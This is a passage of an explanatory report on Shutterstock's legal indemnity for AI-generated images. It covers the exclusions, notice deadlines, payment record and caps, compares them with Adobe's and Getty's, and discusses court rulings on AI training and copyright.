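Even an uncapped contract might not cover everything. If the company spent $8,000 of the legal fees on its own lawyer before Shutterstock had a chance to assess the claim, it would not get that money back. If it also spent $40,000 reprinting the brochure, Shutterstock could refuse to reimburse the reprinting, because the terms exclude indirect losses and require customers to stop using a disputed image at their own expense.

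### Losing the cover through an edit or a late notice

If the company's designer changed the picture before printing it, the outcome of a claim should depend on what the designer did. The licence allows customers to modify images, but the warranty applies only to unaltered ones.

If the resemblance to the photograph came from a striped tower and a fishing boat that the designer added, the exclusion for modifications clearly applies. Shutterstock would owe nothing, and the company would pay the full $180,000 even under an uncapped contract.

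If the designer only cropped the sky and added a title, it is less clear whether the indemnity applies. The company could argue that the picture already copied the photograph when it was downloaded, so the original warranty was false and the crop caused none of the loss. Shutterstock could reply that it never warranted the cropped version. The company has the better argument, since the exclusion applies only to losses that result from a change. But the company would need the original file to prove this, and it might have to go to arbitration. The published terms place arbitration in New York for customers in the United States and several other countries, and in Dublin for customers elsewhere.

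Designers crop, retouch or add text to most images they publish, so this problem could affect many customers. Shutterstock says its AI editing tools have guardrails to stop customers from making edits that its licences do not cover. These may help with edits on the platform, but not with changes made in other software after the download. The safest approach is to send the finished design for review and ask Shutterstock to confirm in writing that the indemnity covers the edits.

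A late notice could cost the company just as much. If the photographer's letter reaches the marketing department on a Monday, the company has until the following Monday to notify Shutterstock, assuming no public holidays. If the letter sits in a shared inbox for two weeks before a lawyer sees it, the company has missed the deadline, because it reasonably should have known of the claim when the letter arrived. An arbitrator might excuse a delay that did no harm, but Shutterstock made timely notice a condition of the indemnity and could refuse to pay any of the $180,000. Marketing staff and outside agencies therefore need to know where to forward a complaint on the day they receive it.

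## Judging how much the indemnity is worth

The value of Shutterstock's indemnity to a customer depends on how likely a claim is and how much of it Shutterstock would pay. Critics have argued that claims are too unlikely for the indemnity to matter, and that Shutterstock would pay too little if one came.

### The marketing criticism

The main objection, which Digiday raised when Shutterstock announced the indemnity in July 2023, is that it might be "more of a marketing ploy" than a real risk taken on for clients. Shutterstock said it already had permission to use the training images, so its customers were unlikely to face a claim and the promise would cost the company little.

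Shutterstock uses indemnity as a selling point. Its *Form 10-K* for 2024, an annual report to investors, presents indemnification as one reason businesses can use its content "confidently".

Katherine Gardner, a partner at the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, told Digiday that more reassurance that content is licensed would "reduce a lot of friction when making these deals" and help them through legal review. Her point answers the criticism only in part, because a promise can cost the seller little and still be useful to the buyer. If a company's lawyers reject every supplier that offers no indemnity, the marketing team benefits from the promise even if nobody ever sues.

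The indemnity's usefulness depends heavily on its cap. If one in 10,000 reviewed images leads to a claim costing $180,000, as in the lighthouse example, uncapped cover would cost Shutterstock an average of $18 per image, while cover capped at $10,000 would cost $1. A small business that could not survive a $180,000 bill might gladly pay more than $18 per image for uncapped cover. It would have much less reason to want capped cover, which would leave it with most of the bill.

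The criticism also relies on Shutterstock's claim that the training images are licensed. If OpenAI trained its models partly on unlicensed images, as its own documents indicate, then Shutterstock accepted more risk than Digiday supposed, and customers needed the indemnity more.

Even fully licensed training data would not rule out infringement claims over generated images. However, according to TechTarget's *The need for tools such as Getty Generative AI by iStock*, Grant Farhall, Getty's chief product officer, was confident that Getty's generator "can't produce visuals that would violate trademark or copyright" because Getty knew everything in the training set. His argument works better for copyright than for trademarks. Copyright infringement requires copying, and a model can hardly copy a photograph it never received. But a customer can supply someone else's photograph as a reference image,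 and a stock library can contain pictures that a contributor had no right to upload. A generated logo can infringe a trademark without any copying if it is likely to confuse buyers.

Dana Rao, as Adobe's general counsel, was more careful in Adobe's marketing material. He said the company would indemnify Firefly output that "looks like someone else's work" because it knew where its data came from. On this view, licensing makes the risk small enough to insure, though some risk remains.

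The critics have a better argument about Shutterstock's human review than about its licensing. Shutterstock can reject the images most likely to cause trouble before it accepts any risk for their content. The customer still benefits, because it can drop a rejected image before publication and is covered for whatever the reviewer missed.

### What Shutterstock has paid

In its annual report for 2025, filed on 17 February 2026, Shutterstock said it had made "no material payments for losses on customer indemnification claims" that year and had recorded no liabilities for them. It also said it believed its insurance would adequately cover such claims, although some customers have unlimited indemnity. Shutterstock (2026) also reported no material payments for the three months to June 2026.

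The statement is reassuring about the company's indemnities as a whole. Shutterstock made it before counting any money recovered from insurers, so it would have to reflect any large payments that insurers reimbursed. The company also reported no material copyright lawsuit against itself. The legal matters it described were shareholder complaints about a planned merger with Getty and a federal investigation of its subscription practices.

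The record is much weaker evidence about AI images, because it also covers indemnities for photographs, video and music, and Shutterstock's notes on indemnification do not mention AI. The company may have paid little because its generated images are safe, or because it has indemnified very few of them. To tell which, a customer would need to know how many AI images Shutterstock has reviewed, how many claims it has received and how many it has refused.

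"Material" also means large enough to matter to investors. If Shutterstock had paid 20 customers $10,000 each, the $200,000 total would have been about 0.02 percent of its 2024 revenue of $935 million. It could have left those payments, or 20 refusals to pay, out of its accounts, though any refusal might have been serious for the customer.

The value of an unlimited indemnity also depends on Shutterstock's ability to pay. According to secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026), the company lost $197.8 million in the third quarter of 2026. Almost all of the loss came from writing down goodwill, an accounting charge that uses no cash. Shutterstock still had $110.5 million in cash, so it could easily pay a $180,000 claim today. But a claim may arrive years after the customer licenses an image, and the number of subscribers had fallen from 1,060,000 to 890,000.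 A customer with a lot at stake has reason to ask how much insurance Shutterstock carries and whether the policy covers AI-generated images.

### Is the cap really the licence fee?

Terms.Law, a website that scores companies' contracts, gives Shutterstock 35 out of 100 for indemnification and liability. It criticises the company for capping its liability at the licence fees a customer has paid. If that cap applied to the indemnity, a customer who paid $10 for an image would get at most $10 towards a lawsuit.

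The published licence contradicts this, because its indemnity limits are fixed sums that do not depend on the price paid. Terms.Law quotes no clause in support. The closest match is the enterprise Media licence that Mireles describes, but its cap is partly linked to the customer's spending, not set at the price of a single image.

Terms.Law is right that the customer must also indemnify Shutterstock. A better complaint about the standard cap is that $10,000 is too little for a serious claim.

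### How Adobe and Getty compare

Adobe and Getty sell the closest alternatives. Getty had agreed to merge with Shutterstock, but it announced on 30 June 2026 that its board had decided to end the agreement.

Adobe (2026) offers its standard Firefly indemnity to Creative Cloud team and enterprise customers on certain plans. Cover begins when the user exports the image from an eligible program, and no human review is required. Adobe pays up to $10,000 per image or per claim. Customers with negotiated agreements may have different limits, because the supplement that adds Firefly cover to those contracts sets no cap (Adobe, 2024).

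Getty Images (2026) applies its ordinary indemnity to everything a customer makes with its AI generator, and it also requires no prior review. The licence sets no dollar limit, but Getty advertises cover from $50,000 per image on its sales page and reserves uncapped cover for enterprise plans. Getty appears to have narrowed its offer since 2023. Loeb & Loeb's *Indemnity protection from AI platforms is coming* (2023) reports that the tool's standard licence then included "uncapped indemnification". Getty's cheaper iStock generator launched in 2024 with $10,000 of cover.

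| | Shutterstock | Adobe Firefly | Getty Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets cover for output claims | Enterprise customers | Team and enterprise customers on eligible plans | Customers of its AI generator |
| Human review first | Yes | No | No |
| Cap | Depends on the contract, generally $10,000 per customer | $10,000 per image or claim on standard terms | From $50,000 per image, none for enterprise |
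| Outside companies' models | Apparently included | Only under some contracts | Getty advertises only its own model |

If all three companies accepted the lighthouse claim, Adobe would pay $10,000 of the $180,000 on its standard terms and Getty would pay $50,000 on its entry-level plan. A Getty enterprise customer, or a Shutterstock customer with unlimited cover, would owe nothing. Getty therefore has the best published offer for a small business, which Shutterstock probably wouldn't cover for output claims. A large company may do equally well with Shutterstock if it negotiates a high cap and can wait a day or two for each review.

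The exclusions matter as well as the caps. Adobe does not cover claims that arise from changing an image, even in Adobe's own software, or from combining it with other material. Getty treats an image as unmodified no matter how many times the customer regenerates it, which helps designers who refine a picture inside the generator. But Getty does not cover claims that result from a prompt or reference image containing a name, likeness, logo or artwork the customer had no right to use, so a designer who types a film character's name could lose cover. Shutterstock's customers would need to check their own contracts for a similar exclusion.

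Adobe is more forgiving than Shutterstock about late notice. It can refuse to pay only to the extent that the delay harmed its position, whereas Shutterstock sets a deadline of five business days.

Outside models are harder to compare. In a help page, Adobe (2025) listed models from Google, OpenAI, Runway and others in its products and left users to decide whether each was safe for commercial use. Its Firefly product description excludes features powered by such models from the Firefly indemnity. Adobe's *Creative Partner Model Supplemental Coverage* (2026) now indemnifies output from a list of partner models, but only for customers whose plans refer to those terms. This cover is also narrower, because it includes copyright but excludes commercial uses that violate a trademark, and it does not apply if the customer should have known that the image was likely to infringe.

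Creative Bloq's *Adobe claims its AI tools are 'commercially safe'* argues that adding outside models compromised Adobe's core message about safety. Adobe's spokesperson replied that customers explore ideas with partner models and switch to Firefly for the final work. Customers would find it difficult to work this way on Shutterstock's platform, where Model Match chooses the model automatically. But in June 2026 Shutterstock advertised its indemnity for "AI-generated content" without excluding any model. If its contracts match the advertisement, Shutterstock gives broader cover for outside models than Adobe does by default.

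### What recent court rulings change

Courts have so far ruled mainly on training claims. Gould (2026), in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, recalls Getty's case against Stability AI. Getty lost most of the case at the High Court in London in November 2025. During the trial, it had dropped its claim about the training itself because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was an infringing copy, because the model did not store the pictures. She found limited trademark infringement where generated images reproduced Getty's watermarks.

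In the United States, two federal judges ruled on AI training in June 2025, both in cases about books. William Alsup held that fair use, an exception to copyright, allowed the AI company Anthropic to train on books it had bought, but not to keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days after Alsup's decision, but wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

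Shutterstock indemnifies everyone who licenses an AI image against claims over how the model was trained. That protection will be worth less if more courts find training lawful, because fewer of those claims will succeed. Alsup's ruling still gives customers a reason to ask how a model's developer obtained its data.

These decisions do much less to reduce the risk of output claims. The watermark finding in London concerned what the generator produced, and Disney and Universal sued the image company Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of their characters. The defendants in all of these cases were AI developers, not businesses that had merely published a generated picture. This is consistent with Shutterstock's record of no material payments, although a customer's private settlement would not appear in any court ruling.

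### Losses and harms outside the indemnity

An indemnity does not give the customer copyright in the image. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tried to register a picture that he said his AI system had made on its own. The US Copyright Office refused, and the courts upheld the refusal. The title of Webber (2026), *The Supreme Court Just Confirmed AI Images Can't Be Owned*, overstates the outcome. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, which left the lower court's decision in place without endorsing it. That decision leaves open how much human work on a generated image would be enough for copyright.

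Adobe warns its customers that Firefly output "may not be protectable" and that other users may generate something similar. If a rival copied the travel company's lighthouse image, the company might have no way to stop it, and Shutterstock would owe nothing because nobody had made a claim against the company. The rival might even be able to license the image from Shutterstock, which adds images from its generator to the collection it licenses to others. Getty promises never to do this with its customers' generated images.

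Damage to reputation falls outside the cover too, even if travellers cancel their bookings on learning that the advertised lighthouse does not exist.

Artists gain little from the indemnity, because its purpose is to protect customers from claims that artists and others might bring. In the lighthouse example, Shutterstock would pay the photographer's settlement, but it could also hire lawyers to contest her claim. Neither payment would go to the contributors whose work trained the model. Companies can also offer legal cover before settling how to pay artists. When Adobe announced its indemnity, Creative Bloq pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how to compensate the stock contributors whose images trained Firefly. Shutterstock set up its Contributor Fund before offering its indemnity, but the indemnity does not oblige it to keep paying contributors or to pay them more.

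An indemnity can still encourage better conduct, because a company that pays for infringing images has a reason to prevent them. A $10,000 cap weakens that incentive, which applies only to harms that someone can sue over. It gives the company no reason to fix a generator that shows mostly men as chief executives. Gardner told Digiday that licensing can conflict with fairness, since models need large amounts of varied data to become more accurate and less biased. A developer that trains on a smaller licensed library to lower its legal risk could end up with a model that represents people less well.
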